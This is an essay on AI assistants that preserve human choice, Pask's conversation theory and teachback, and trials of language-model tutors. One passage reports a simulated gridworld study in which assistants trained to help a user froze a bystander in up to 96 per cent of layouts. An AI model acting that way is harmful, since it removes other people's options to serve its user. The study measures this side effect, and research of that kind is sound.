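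In 2005 the AI researchers Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced a formal measure of something similar. They defined empowerment as the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about the later state of its surroundings. If someone can reliably bring about any one of eight outcomes, her empowerment is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If all her possible actions lead to the same outcome, it is zero. Recent work on AI assistants builds on this measure. Von Foerster's imperative anticipated this work but probably did not influence two of the main papers, one on coding and one on bystanders, since neither cites him.

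Ellis and colleagues trained a coding assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and stop when the programmer has a decision to make. Their method cuts an existing program at a random point. It then multiplies together the probabilities that a language model assigns to each piece of what follows, and trains the assistant to suggest the longest continuation whose product stays above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the first four probabilities are 0.95, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.3. The product is 0.81 after three pieces and 0.24 after four, so the assistant learns to write three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer.

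Eighteen people then spent 15 minutes each with this assistant and with an untrained model whose suggestions had a length limit, without knowing which was which. Afterwards, 78 per cent said they would rather use the trained assistant. Participants accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 per cent of the other model's, and deleted less of what they had accepted. This is good evidence that people liked the assistant, but the study did not measure whether they had more choices. The trained assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, averaging 44 characters, while the other model made about 333, averaging 82, so participants may have preferred fewer and shorter interruptions. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants in practice, also warns that optimising an assistant for users' short-term satisfaction may undermine their empowerment in the long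 term. Fifteen minutes is too short to reveal such an effect.

The method avoids guessing the programmer's goal, but it still assumes that she would rather not write code a language model can predict. That is probably true of an experienced programmer, though a student may need to write that code to learn. The two cases can't be told apart from the training data, especially since another language model wrote the programs that stood in for human work.

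### Whose choices?

An assistant can also increase one person's choices while reducing someone else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant on a grid of 25 squares. The user and the bystander each tried to reach a series of goals, and the assistant could move boxes that blocked their way. The researchers trained some assistants to increase the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. They counted the bystander as disempowered if its actions influenced what happened next less than they would have with an assistant that acted at random.

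Assistants disempowered the bystander in between 27 and 96 per cent of the layouts, depending on their abilities and training. Both extremes came from assistants that could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps. The rate was 96 per cent for those trained to help with the user's goal and 27 per cent for those trained to increase the user's empowerment. The researchers suggest that the assistants trained to help with the user's goal treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze it to stop them. An empowerment objective was therefore much safer for bystanders in this case, though it still disempowered some of them. In one layout the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant learned to leave the box there because moving it would not help the user.

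The researchers also trained the assistant to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The bystander had previously lost out in 106 layouts. It now gained in 52 per cent of them, with no significant change in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. Yang and colleagues gave both parties equal weight, and acknowledge that there is no correct answer about whom to favour. Their simulated people followed fixed rules, whereas a real bystander whose way was repeatedly blocked would presumably complain or go somewhere else.

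A simple sum allows a large gain for one person to make up for another's loss. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a formula that limits this. They measure a person's power by how many possible goals she could attain, without trying to guess which goals she actually has. If she can attain any one of *k* goals for certain, her power is *I* = log₂ *k*. The power of a whole group is:

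*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−*ξI*)

The sum runs over everyone in the group, and a larger *ξ* gives more weight to the people with the least power. With *ξ* = 1, two people who can each attain 8 goals have 3 bits each, so *P* = −log₂(1/8 + 1/8) = 2. If one of them could attain 32 goals and the other only 2, they would have 5 bits and 1 bit, and *P* would fall to about 0.9. The formula gives the equal arrangement the higher score, whereas von Foerster's imperative, if read as a simple count, would favour the unequal one because it has 34 attainable goals instead of 16.

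This is a more careful answer to whose choices matter, but it is only theoretical so far, because Heitzig and Potham leave the experiments to a companion paper. It also leaves important decisions to the designer, who has to specify the possible goals, the value of *ξ* and a model of how people behave. In their scheme, a goal is a set of possible states of the world. Unless the designer's model records who did the work, the scheme can't distinguish the student's goal of writing a program without help from having the assistant write it for her.

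### Objections and replies

If every description depends on an observer, one description may seem as good as any other. Von Foerster denied that he was replacing objectivity with subjectivity. He considered the demand for objectivity nonsensical, and argued that the negation of a nonsensical proposition is nonsensical too. This reply is weak because it relies on an extreme definition of objectivity, under which none of the observer's properties may enter the description. Scientists usually make a more modest and sensible demand, such as that a result stay the same when someone else repeats the measurement.

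Von Foerster's string of digits suggests a better answer. An observer can choose whether to read the digits as numerals or as English words, but once she chooses English, she can't choose whether the words are in alphabetical order. Similarly, the designer and the student can judge the coding assistant by different standards, but neither can choose how many suggestions the student accepted or whether she can program without it. Stating the purpose makes a verdict easier to check, because other people know which facts would count against it.

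The charge that second-order cybernetics has little experimental content is harder to answer. Ashby's homeostat could have failed to find a stable setting, but no experiment could refute "Anything said is said by an observer", a maxim that von Foerster took from the Chilean neurophysiologist Humberto Maturana. Von Foerster seems to have accepted this, since he defended the maxim by quoting a colleague's remark that a tautology can convey a surprising amount. The results about non-trivial machines and repeated operations have more content, but they are mathematical and would hold even if nobody counted the observer in.

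The objection succeeds against second-order cybernetics as a theory that predicts behaviour, but it is weaker if the proposal is a rule about what to record, since such a rule can be useful without being testable. Ellis and colleagues, for example, could have asked each participant what she wanted from a coding assistant before asking which one she preferred. They could then have compared the preferences of people who wanted to finish quickly with those of people who wanted to learn.

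Von Foerster's observer is also very abstract, with a language and a purpose but no employer, income or access to the code. The designer in the earlier example can rewrite the objective, while the student can only ignore the assistant or turn it off, and perhaps not even that if her course requires her to use it. Von Foerster did consider society, since he extended Maturana's maxim by adding that anything said is also said *to* an observer, and he regarded two observers with a shared language as the nucleus of a society. But his main concern was that people be free to stipulate their own purposes, and stipulating a purpose does not give anyone the power to act on it. A useful second-order description would therefore have to include what each observer can change.

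It would also need to deal with observers whose purposes conflict. Von Foerster knew this part was missing. In his lecture for Luhmann, he listed as an unsolved problem how two autonomous systems can combine to form a third, and gave the attempts to make peace in Bosnia as an example. He complained that Maturana and the other scientists who developed the theory of self-producing systems had supplied no rules for combining such systems. He hoped to make progress with the mathematics of functions that act on other functions. This might show what two coupled systems will settle into, but it could not determine whose purpose should take priority.

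## Pask's conversation theory and teachback

Von Foerster wanted rules for how two autonomous systems can combine. Pask had already proposed such rules for the case where two participants come to understand the same topic. He published them in three books in 1975 and 1976, with help from Bernard Scott, Dionysius Kallikourdis and others at his company, System Research.

The theory grew out of Pask's teaching machines. SAKI could register that a trainee had pressed the right key, which was enough for key-punching. But a student of probability can give the right answer without understanding it. Conversation theory specifies what a learner must do to show that she understands a topic, and how a teacher or teaching machine can check whether she does.

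### Concepts, minds and brains

Pask defined a concept as "a procedure for doing something", whereas people often think of it as something stored in the mind. *What is conversation theory?* (Manning, 2021) quotes this definition from the first of the three books. Someone who has the concept of a circle can produce one, for instance by drawing it, and can check the result. If she draws it freehand, sees that it bulges on one side and corrects it, she is running a feedback loop with the circle as its goal.

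A memory, in this theory, is a procedure that reproduces a concept. If Con(*T*) is someone's concept of a topic *T*, and Mem(*T*) her memory of it, then:

Mem(*T*) → Con(*T*) → *T*

Suppose a woman has forgotten how to find the area of a triangle, but works it out again by cutting a rectangle in half. In Pask's terms, she had lost the concept but still had the memory, which is the ability to reconstruct it.

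Pask called a coherent body of such procedures a P-individual, short for psychological individual. The brain or machine that runs the procedures is an M-individual, or mechanical individual. In *Gordon Pask's Conversation Theory and Interaction of Actors Theory*, Tilak, Manning and colleagues (2024) compare the two to software and hardware. One of Pask's examples of a P-individual was a character in a play, which any competent actor can perform. Hamlet, for instance, is a P-individual, and the actor playing him supplies the M-individual.

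P-individuals and brains need not match one to one. A student who sets herself questions and then answers them runs two P-individuals, a teacher and a learner, in one brain. An organisation can be a single P-individual spread over many brains. Because a P-individual is not defined in terms of neurons, the definition leaves open whether a computer could run one.

Even a thermostat would have a concept by the first definition alone, since it brings about 20 degrees and checks the result. But Pask's account of understanding requires being able to rebuild the procedure and explain it in other terms, and a thermostat can do neither.

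### "How" and "why"

Pask held that a conversation about a topic has at least two levels. Scott (2017) explains in *On Messages* that the "how" level concerns doing a topic, meaning how to recognise it, make it or keep it going, while the "why" level explains the topic in terms of other topics. In a chemistry lesson, a teacher can show a reaction, describe how to bring it about and explain why it happens, then ask the learner to do the same. Teacher and learner also need what Pask called a modelling facility, a place to demonstrate what they mean, such as a laboratory bench or a sheet of paper.

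The entailment mesh is a map of the topics that shows which can be derived from which others. Pask called it an entailment structure in his 1976 papers. It usually gives several routes through a subject, unlike a textbook, which gives one. Each topic also has its own set of instructions for what somebody may do to model or explain it.

Scott describes further levels of conversation beyond the topic, at which people discuss how the learner studies and why she is studying at all. The basic model leaves these levels out. It begins after the participants have chosen the topic and the learner has agreed to learn it as the teacher presents it, so the goal is already set. The model does not cover whether agreement about a topic can help people who want different things.

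### A teachback on three topics

On a steady journey, distance, time and speed form a small mesh in which each can be derived from the other two. For example, a teacher might explain that a train covering 120 kilometres in two hours has a speed of 60 kilometres an hour, because speed is distance divided by time. He would then ask the learner to explain speed to him.

The learner answers that speed is distance divided by time, and that 120 divided by 2 is 60. This is correct, but someone who had only memorised the teacher's sentence would give the same answer. So the teacher asks her how fast a cyclist rode if he set off at 9.40, arrived at 10.10 and covered 8 kilometres. She divides 8 by 30 and gets about 0.27 kilometres an hour, which is much slower than walking. When the teacher asks why she divided, she repeats the formula. She has no reliable procedure for finding a speed, and she can't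 explain speed in terms of distance and time.

The teacher gives her a strip of paper marked in kilometres and asks her to show where the cyclist was at 10.10 and where he would have been half an hour later at the same pace. She marks 8 and then 16. She now says that speed is how far the cyclist would get in a whole hour, so she has to double what he covered in half an hour. If the teacher had told her to convert minutes into hours, she would have got the cyclist problem right, but she would only have had one more sentence to repeat.

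That explanation might work only for half-hours, so the teacher tests the other links in the mesh. He asks how long the cyclist would take to ride 24 kilometres. The learner marks 16 for the first hour, sees that 8 are left, and answers an hour and a half. She explains that the time is the number of 16-kilometre stretches that fit into the distance. When the teacher asks how far the cyclist would go in 45 minutes, she takes three quarters of 16 and answers 12 kilometres. She has now derived each topic from the other two and applied them to cases the teacher had not worked through. This meets the standard in Pask's *Styles and Strategies of Learning* (1976) that a learner understands a topic once she has both explained and derived it.

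The paper strip matters because the topics in a mesh can be explained only in terms of one another. In one of Pask's examples, a student compares a termites' nest to an ant hill, and the ant hill to a city. When asked about the city, he compares it to an ant hill again. If he can't describe any organisation that all three share, he has connected the topics without understanding any of them.

### Two routes to the same topic

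The teacher and learner can agree even though the teacher finds a speed by dividing and the learner works out how far something would travel in an hour. Pangaro describes the general case, in which one participant derives a topic *T* from *P* and *Q*, and the other derives it from *R* and *S*. They have what Pask called an agreement over an understanding if each can reproduce the other's derivation and both derivations lead to the same topic. Pask wrote the shared topic as *T*\* because each person's own *T* also includes experiences that the other has not had.

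In the example, the teacher must be able to double 8 kilometres to get 16, and the learner must be able to divide 8 kilometres by half an hour. If each could only use their own method, matching answers might be a coincidence.

A harder problem can reveal a difference between the learner's understanding and the teacher's. Suppose the cyclist rides 10 kilometres at 10 kilometres an hour and returns at 20. He covers 20 kilometres in an hour and a half, so his average speed is about 13.3 kilometres an hour. The learner gets the same answer if she applies her method to the whole journey, dividing 20 kilometres by three half-hours to get about 6.7, then doubling it. But if she averages the two speeds and answers 15, she and the teacher had agreed only about journeys at a steady speed. As with von Foerster's boxes, more than one rule can fit the same answers, so teachback gives good evidence of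 agreement on the kinds of case tried and weaker evidence about other kinds.

### CASTE and THOUGHTSTICKER

Pask, Scott and Kallikourdis built CASTE, the Course Assembly System and Tutorial Environment, to hold such conversations by machine. Tilak and colleagues describe its display of linked topics, which sat above three panels. The student used one panel to choose what to learn and another, the modelling facility, to give demonstrations and explanations. The third recorded how certain the student was about a topic. Pask and his colleagues tested the system by teaching probability theory to students from art and technical colleges.

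The student chose her own route through the mesh. CASTE, with a person monitoring it, kept prompting her for demonstrations and explanations until she met the standard, and then the topic's light turned green. The system also agreed on a learning strategy with her and tried to keep her uncertainty within limits, so the work was neither too confusing nor too predictable.

CASTE updated its record of the student as she worked and used it to select what to offer her next. Its map of probability theory came from a subject expert and stayed the same during the lesson. If a student had found a valid derivation that the expert had left out, somebody would presumably have had to add it for her. The adaptation was therefore mutual only in a limited sense, because the student changed her understanding of probability while the machine changed only its record of her.

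THOUGHTSTICKER followed in the 1970s and let people change the map. A user entered a fragment of knowledge, such as the claim that speed follows from distance and time. As Scott explains, the program added links to make the fragment circular, then removed others to produce new perspectives. For example, it might propose explaining time by distance and speed. The user could accept, reject or modify the proposal. Students could also work with the course designer to improve the whole mesh.

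The program generated these proposals from the pattern of links alone. If a user had entered that a wet road follows from rain and poor drainage, it could equally have proposed that rain follows from a wet road and poor drainage. It relied on the user to notice the error. THOUGHTSTICKER's stored mesh changed, and the change could outlast the session, but the mesh had no procedure of its own for making a road wet or recognising rain, so by Pask's definition it was a record of people's concepts.

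### Serialists and holists

Students who had to explain everything they learned tended to use one of two strategies. Serialists took one topic at a time and moved on only when they were certain of it. Holists worked on several topics at once and looked for relations between them. According to Pask, students kept to the strategy they had adopted, even if it wasn't working, unless they received strong advice or moved to another subject.

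Pask and Scott studied this in the early 1970s by teaching people about invented animals called Gandlemullers, so nobody could know about them beforehand. A serialist might ask whether one kind of Gandlemuller had "sprongs". A holist was more likely to ask whether one kind came with more varieties of "mounds" than another. Some holists invented categories of their own. One called the types discovered first "gentle" and the later ones "aggressive". The material did not mention temperament or the order of discovery, but this holist successfully used the labels to remember real differences.

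Pask used the terms "operation learners" and "comprehension learners" for people who leaned towards these strategies in ordinary study, and called those who could use both "versatile". To identify them in advance, his team wrote a test about a spy ring. Students memorised lists of which spies could communicate with which in 1880, 1885, 1890, 1895 and 1900. Comprehension learners could often explain what had gone wrong with the network around 1885. Operation learners were better at listing the routes by which Abel could have reached Boris in 1890.

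Each type had a characteristic failing. Comprehension learners sometimes relied on empty analogies, such as the one about ant hills and cities. Pask called this globetrotting. Operation learners sometimes failed to use a good analogy, which he called improvidence. An improvident student might learn how an electrical oscillator works and then study mechanical oscillators from scratch, despite knowing that the same equations govern both. Across all the students, spy-ring scores correlated weakly with globetrotting (0.30) and improvidence (0.26), but the correlations were stronger among those who did badly on the test.

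### Matched and mismatched teaching

Pask claimed that people learn far more from material that fits their learning strategy. In one early experiment, students worked through a programmed text about the invented animals for about an hour and a half. Those whose text matched their strategy averaged 29.5 out of 30 on a later test, while those whose text did not match averaged 13.7.

A larger experiment used 62 students from two polytechnics. The researchers first let them study freely, and classified them by how they went about it. Each student then learned one subject from a matching text and another from a mismatched one. The subjects were the Gandlemullers, a genetic system called the operon, and a task in probabilistic inference. The whole experiment took each student between 20 and 24 hours. These are the average test scores, in per cent:

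| Learners | Subject | Matched | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, operation | Gandlemullers | 90.9 | 33.0 |
| Group 1, operation | Operon | 90.8 | 34.9 |
| Group 1, comprehension | Gandlemullers | 91.0 | 45.6 |
| Group 1, comprehension | Operon | 90.0 | 47.0 |
| Group 2, operation | Operon | 92.0 | 35.3 |
| Group 2, operation | Probability | 98.0 | 32.8 |
| Group 2, comprehension | Operon | 92.9 | 38.8 |
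| Group 2, comprehension | Probability | 93.7 | 43.0 |

(The fourth row reverses the printed figures. Pask's table has 47.0 for matched and 90.0 for mismatched, but he also reports that every student did better when matched, so the printer or typist probably swapped them.)

Each student experienced both conditions, so differences in general ability can't explain the result. It also can't be explained by one text being better overall, because each type of learner did well with the text on which the other type did badly.

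But a gap of 43 to 65 points is suspiciously large for a change in how a text presents the same material. Pask's team classified the students and designed the texts, and a text written to be unsuitable may be worse than any a student would ordinarily meet. The team also influenced the classification, because it rejected the students who adopted no strategy (fewer than one in ten) and an experimenter could persuade the others to use a strategy they were good at.

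In an earlier comparison on CASTE, which has more to do with adaptation, students learned probability theory in four ways. They averaged about 31 per cent with a fixed programme that didn't match their strategy and 61 per cent with one that did. Students who chose freely what to study averaged 52 per cent, with very wide variation. When CASTE kept adjusting to each student's uncertainty, the average was 96 per cent. If these figures are right, continual adjustment helped more than choosing the right type of programme at the start. However, the groups had only eight or ten students each, and Pask took the 61 per cent figure from a separate experiment.

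### What teachback added

The 62 students also took part in a test of teachback. After learning one subject, they had to teach the material back until they showed that they understood it. After learning the other, they went through a similar routine but only had to give correct responses. Pask reported each group's later test score as a percentage of its score before the teachback. These percentages ranged from 84 to 116 when groups had to show understanding, and from 38 to 71 when they only had to give correct responses.

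The stricter standard may have kept some students at work longer, so extra study could explain part of the difference. A later experiment with INTUITION, a version of the system that Pask's team took into schools, makes this less likely. Eleven students who had to explain each topic averaged 96.5 per cent on a written test and spent 9.3 minutes per topic. Ten others, who only had to answer multiple-choice questions, averaged 67.7 per cent and spent 12.2 minutes. However, the students who explained topics all came from one grammar school, where Pask's team studied them carefully, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

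Pask thought students also learned something about how they learn, and could carry it from one subject to another. He tried to teach this directly to 24 students in five two-hour sessions. They took an exam on difficult extracts from authors such as Jung and Wittgenstein, were trained to relate topics and notice faults like globetrotting, and then took another exam on different extracts. Their average score rose, while about a dozen paid volunteers who studied the same texts without the training didn't improve. Eight of the 24 had done well from the start, and three did worse after the training. These three favoured operation learning, and their diagrams of the topics broke up into small, unconnected pieces.

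### Critics and a later test

Research on learning styles has since acquired a poor reputation. In the best-known critique, published in 2008, the psychologist Harold Pashler and colleagues argued that to support a claim about matching teaching to learning style, researchers must classify the learners, assign them at random to different methods, give everyone the same test, and show that the best method for one type is not the best for the other. Pashler and colleagues found very few studies that met this standard, and several of those contradicted the claim.

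Tilak and colleagues, who cite this critique, reply that Pask's strategies are about relations between concepts, and so differ from contemporary learning styles. They are right, since a preference for pictures over words, for example, differs from a habit of studying several topics at once. Pask's results also show the crossover that critics ask for. But despite this distinction, his claim needs independent replication, like any claim that matching improves learning.

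Barbour (1993), in *Learning Strategies*, tested Pask's ideas in a school for a doctoral thesis at the University of Waikato. He gave a questionnaire about learning preferences to 195 people aged between 12 and 50. He also had one class use the BBC Domesday System, a computerised library of maps and images, and recorded what they did. For teachback, the students assembled slideshows from the library. Both preferences and behaviour varied from person to person, as Pask would have expected, but the preferences students reported were barely correlated with how they worked.

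Pask had reported something similar. Some of his students chose a strategy they couldn't use well, usually because they felt they ought to work through material in order, as most schools and examinations required. Giving those students the material they preferred would have made the problem worse. Barbour's result is a serious problem for anyone who matches lessons to questionnaire answers, but less of one for Pask, who classified people by watching them learn.

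Barbour concluded that the evidence supported Pask's claim that people learn in different ways, but he left the claim about matching undecided. He based that second judgment on philosophical argument, so his thesis neither replicates nor refutes the enormous differences Pask reported. The teachback results are a safer guide for teachers because they don't depend on sorting learners into types.

### Can a machine be a full participant?

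Under Pask's distinction between P-individuals and M-individuals, a participant in a conversation is a body of procedures. Computers run procedures, so a computer could in principle be a participant. In 1976 Pask published a diagram of a conversation between an architect and an "architecture machine". Pangaro points out that the two sides are broadly symmetrical, since both learn, develop goals and make things in the same environment. He considers Pask's proposal much bolder than others of the period, in which computers helped people to think but were not design partners.

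Pangaro concedes, however, that the chapter was hardly a blueprint for building such a machine. One of his own programs picks out passages from web pages for a reader, and he calls it a "surrogate" participant. Scott uses the same word and thinks it can be useful to treat a machine as standing in for a human partner. He also thinks conversation theory helps a designer build one that supports learning. But he requires at least one participant to be a self-organising system that constructs its own meanings. Two machines that only exchange signals would not qualify, which would seem to exclude the Colloquy of Mobiles. Tilak and colleagues nevertheless include conversations between machines within the theory's scope, although Scott and Pangaro co-wrote that paper.

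Much of the disagreement depends on how much a participant has to change. Pangaro counts an exchange as a conversation if something changes for at least one participant, such as their understanding or values. A student's lesson with CASTE meets this definition because the student changed, and it would do so even if the machine had stayed the same. A conversation in this sense therefore need not involve mutual adaptation.

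Pask set a higher standard in 1972, when he wrote that if a system really teaches, "it must be able to learn from its student", who may take over the role of teacher. CASTE learned about its students but could not learn probability theory from them. In 1976 Pask described his computerised systems more modestly, putting the word "participant" in quotation marks and writing that the student "talks to himself" through such a device. On that account, CASTE enforced the rules of a conversation in which the student played both parts.

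Barbour went further and argued that a computer can't contribute to a conversation in the way a person does. Part of his case draws on Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop (the halting problem). Barbour sketches a similar proof that agreement between participants is undecidable. Such a result rules out a method that works for every possible pair of procedures. A machine can still check whether it and a student get the same speed for a cyclist, or follow both derivations on a particular problem. Human teachers also hold conversations without a method that works for every case.

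A more practical test would reverse the teachback. The learner in the earlier example could explain to the machine how she finds a speed, then ask it to apply her method to a new journey and explain why the method works. The machine should be able to find any mistake she made and, if she was right, still use the method a week later. CASTE would fail at the first step. THOUGHTSTICKER could store her new links but could not use them to find a speed or tell whether they were right.

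A machine that passed might still not meet Glanville's requirements, which Scott reports include respect for the other person's different understanding and a willingness to be changed by it. A problem about cyclists can't confirm respect, but an observer can check whether a machine ever gives up its own derivation when a student offers a better one. Neither of Pask's systems could give up a derivation without a person to make the decision.

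### The problem of obscurity

Very few people are in a position to judge the theory as a whole. Pangaro calls two of the three books "thick and prodigious" and says too few people have read them. His online *Pask Collection* groups Pask's writings by the effort they demand and lists the books under "Maximum Investment". Manning, another sympathetic writer, says the theory has been neglected largely because it is inaccessible. According to *Conversation Theory*, on the reference site Learning Discourses, relatively few commentaries have been published, and most are complimentary.

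The unclear style matters because a theory improves when people who doubt it try to apply it and report where it fails, and they can't do that if they can't tell what it implies. By Pask's own standard, people haven't shown that they understand a theory until they can explain it back, and even informed admirers of his differ over basic terms. Tilak and colleagues use "entailment mesh" for the part of a subject that a particular learner explores, while Manning uses it for what results from combining a practical task with a description of it. Manning's preprint also carries a warning that reviewers found errors and misconceptions in it, which the published version corrects.

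Some parts of the theory would be hard to test even for somebody who had mastered the vocabulary. Pask insisted that it was a strict scientific theory with a conservation principle, like the conservation of energy in physics. He said that conversations conserve consciousness, by which he meant shared awareness of an agreement. Pangaro explains this as the lasting effect of a conversation on the people who had it. But Pask's principle comes with no measurement comparable to measuring the energy in a system before and after a collision.

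The experiments give little support to the formal theory because their results don't depend on most of it. If students remember more after explaining a topic in their own words, that supports teachback, with or without Pask's distinction between P-individuals and M-individuals or his definition of memory as a procedure that reproduces a concept. Teachback has probably been adopted more widely than the rest of the theory because a teacher can use it after reading one page about it.

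The entailment mesh needs an independent check more than any other part of the formal theory, because CASTE judged every student against one. Two people who know a subject could independently draw meshes of the same chapter. If meshes drawn this way rarely matched, whether a student counted as having understood a topic would depend partly on who drew the machine's mesh.

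## From Laurillard's conversational framework to language-model tutors

Diana Laurillard, an educational technologist at Britain's Open University, turned Pask's account of learning into the conversational framework, a diagram that teachers can use to check a lesson plan. Other researchers later used it to think about handheld computers, and one of them has since applied Pask's ideas to language models. Most recent language-model tutors have different origins, but trials of them can show on a much larger scale whether conversation with a machine helps people learn.

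### Two levels of conversation

Laurillard (2002), in *Rethinking Teaching for the Knowledge Society*, described university teaching as a dialogue on two levels. On the upper level, the teacher and student exchange descriptions of a concept. On the lower level, the student acts on a task the teacher has set, gets feedback and tries again. Adaptation and reflection connect the levels. People adapt when they change what they do based on what they now think, and reflect when they revise their thinking based on what happened. The teacher does both too, adapting the task to what the student has said and revising the explanation after watching the student's attempts.

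Laurillard wanted to replace what she called the transmission model, in which an academic explains and a student absorbs. Lecture notes on a website still follow that model, because they contain only the teacher's first statement of a concept. FutureLearn's *Conversational Framework Screencast* illustrates the missing level, practice, with the example of a teacher who explains democracy and can then run a mock election.

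The task also provides a different kind of feedback. Laurillard (2009), in *The pedagogical challenges to collaborative technologies*, distinguished extrinsic feedback, such as a teacher's comment that an answer is wrong, from intrinsic feedback, which comes from the result of the action itself. A child filling a bucket from a beaker can see how much is still missing and correct herself without waiting for a teacher's comment.

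Laurillard took from Pask the idea of learning as a conversation, in which people describe a topic to each other and have somewhere to try things out. But she wrote that her framework, unlike conversation theory, is not an explanatory theory. It has no P-individuals or entailment mesh. The student redescribes the concept to the teacher, which resembles teachback, but the framework sets no standard for this description.

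Laurillard also dropped Pask's idea that the student might take over the role of teacher. In her framework, the teacher defines the concept and designs the task, and what teachers learn is "about teaching, rather than learning about the concept". This is realistic for school physics, where a student is unlikely to correct the teacher's account of force, but less suitable for a research seminar, where a student might correct the teacher.

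### A puck that needs no push

Many people believe that an object needs a steady push to keep moving. A lesson on this belief can go through the whole cycle. The teacher says that an object keeps the same speed and direction unless a net force acts on it. The student objects that a box stops sliding as soon as she stops pushing it. The teacher replies that the floor is pushing back on the box. The student then says that a push has to overcome friction to keep something moving. This is closer, but it still treats motion as needing a push.

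The teacher uses her answer to choose a task. He mounts a small fan on a puck that floats almost without friction on an air table, starts the puck moving at 0.5 metres per second, and asks her to keep its speed steady. She switches on the fan to keep the puck moving. The fan adds 0.2 metres per second every second, so after two seconds the puck is moving at 0.9 metres per second. She turns the fan down to half power, but the puck still speeds up. Its speed becomes steady only when she turns the fan off.

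She now has to revise her description. The fan changed the puck's speed but wasn't needed to maintain it, so the push on the box must only have been cancelling friction. The teacher also has to revise his lesson. He saw her turn the fan down before she tried turning it off, and realises that his opening statement meant little to someone who had only ever pushed things across floors, so next year he will start with friction.

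The lesson needs both levels. If the student had only heard the explanation, she might have learned to repeat it and still switched on the fan, and if she had only played with the puck, she might have decided that air tables are a special case. By the end, her idea of force has changed and so has the teacher's idea of how to explain it, but his own understanding of physics has not.

### From handheld computers to chatbots

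Mike Sharples, another British educational technologist, provides the documented link between Pask and language models. His paper *Disruptive Devices*, about handheld computers for children, based its account of learning on Pask's work. He argued that traditional computer-aided instruction covered only the level of actions. A program could tell a child to look at or do something, but it could not discuss the knowledge it contained, so it could not explore her misunderstandings.

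Sharples, Taylor and Vavoula (2007) adapted Laurillard's diagram in *A Theory of Learning for the Mobile Age*. They replaced the teacher with a "partner", who could be a teacher, another learner or a computer. They put "how" questions on the level of actions and "why" questions on the level of descriptions, which restored Pask's distinction. They also recommended teachback.

They also saw a problem with treating people and computers alike. They wrote that the theory on its own does not give enough importance to the moral and social worth of human learners. Laurillard similarly complained that their theory gave teachers no special position, and she could quote their own admission that it neglected the teacher's role.

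In *Towards social generative AI for education*, Sharples (2023) applied these ideas to ChatGPT and similar systems, citing an essay that Pask published in 1975. The citation is good evidence of influence because Sharples had borrowed from Pask for years and acknowledged it each time. Sharples proposed several roles for a language model in group learning. As a "Socratic opponent", for example, it could defend a position on whether conflict can be fruitful while students took turns challenging it.

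Such a role does not require the model to learn anything. Sharples argued that to participate fully, a model would need to remember its users, learn from its mistakes and explain the "what", "how" and "why" of a conversation. The systems of 2023 started every chat afresh and could not retain what they had learned from earlier ones. Some products have since added memory, but storing a note about a student does not improve the model's understanding of the topic. Other work has taken up Sharples's proposal. *Why it is worth making an effort with GenAI* (2025), for example, discusses his idea that effort should shift between the student and the AI. The proposal remains a research agenda and has not had its own experiment.

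Language models have almost the opposite weakness to the one Sharples saw in earlier computers. They can discuss descriptions at length, but an ordinary chat window doesn't simulate the puck. A student who says that the fan must stay on will probably hear that she is wrong, and why, but she won't see the puck speed up. A tutor that includes a simulation could supply this intrinsic feedback.

Most language-model tutors resemble Pask's machines without any such documented connection. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) reviewed about 88 studies and looked back to two other sources, AutoTutor and knowledge tracing. AutoTutor was a conversational tutor from the early 2000s whose lessons people had to write by hand. Knowledge tracing, a method from the 1990s, uses a student's previous answers to estimate which skills she has mastered. A tutor that estimates how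 much algebra a student knows, chooses a response and then updates the estimate is doing roughly what SAKI did for each key on a keyboard. Pask therefore anticipated such tutors, but the resemblance does not show that he influenced them.

### Practice with help, tests without it

A student with a chatbot can solve more problems without learning how to solve them. The best-known evidence is a randomised trial at a Turkish high school, which Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) describe in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023.

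According to Knowledge at Wharton, the trial had three groups. One practised with GPT Base, an interface much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which was designed with input from teachers to give hints instead of answers. The third practised with traditional resources such as the textbook. All three then took a test without AI.

*Generative AI alone may not be enough* (2025) made a similar comparison in a course on mathematical proof. About 150 students did their first four homework assignments without the tutor. One group then used the tutor for the fifth and sixth assignments, before the other group had access. The table shows the results of both studies. The figures for Turkey come from KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* and are relative to the group that practised without AI.

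| Tutor | Practice with AI | Later test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% more problems correct | 17% worse |
| GPT Tutor | 127% more problems correct | No difference |
| Proof tutor | Homework average of 99.64, against 96.55 without it | No significant difference |

At these rates, a student who would have solved ten practice problems alone would have solved about 15 with GPT Base and 23 with GPT Tutor. Yet the GPT Tutor group did no better on the test than students who had practised alone. Practice scores are therefore very weak evidence that students learn from a tutor. GPT Tutor's safeguards do seem to have prevented most of the harm that GPT Base did.

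*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, suggests in its abstract that students tried to use the chatbot as a "crutch" and did worse on their own when they succeeded. This fits the results, since the version of the chatbot designed to withhold answers did not lower test scores.

The proof course is a weaker test because it could have missed a small effect on learning. Homework scores were already close to the maximum, and only the second midterm allowed a comparison between students who had used the tutor and students who had not, because those who had not got access soon afterwards.

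*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports more favourable results from 274 participants across four areas of mathematics. Those who received written help from ChatGPT gained 17 per cent, while those who received no help gained 1.85 per cent. ChatGPT's help also produced larger gains than help written by human tutors, but that difference was not statistically significant. These results need not contradict the Turkish trial, because students can learn from a worked solution if they study it but may learn little if they only copy the answer.

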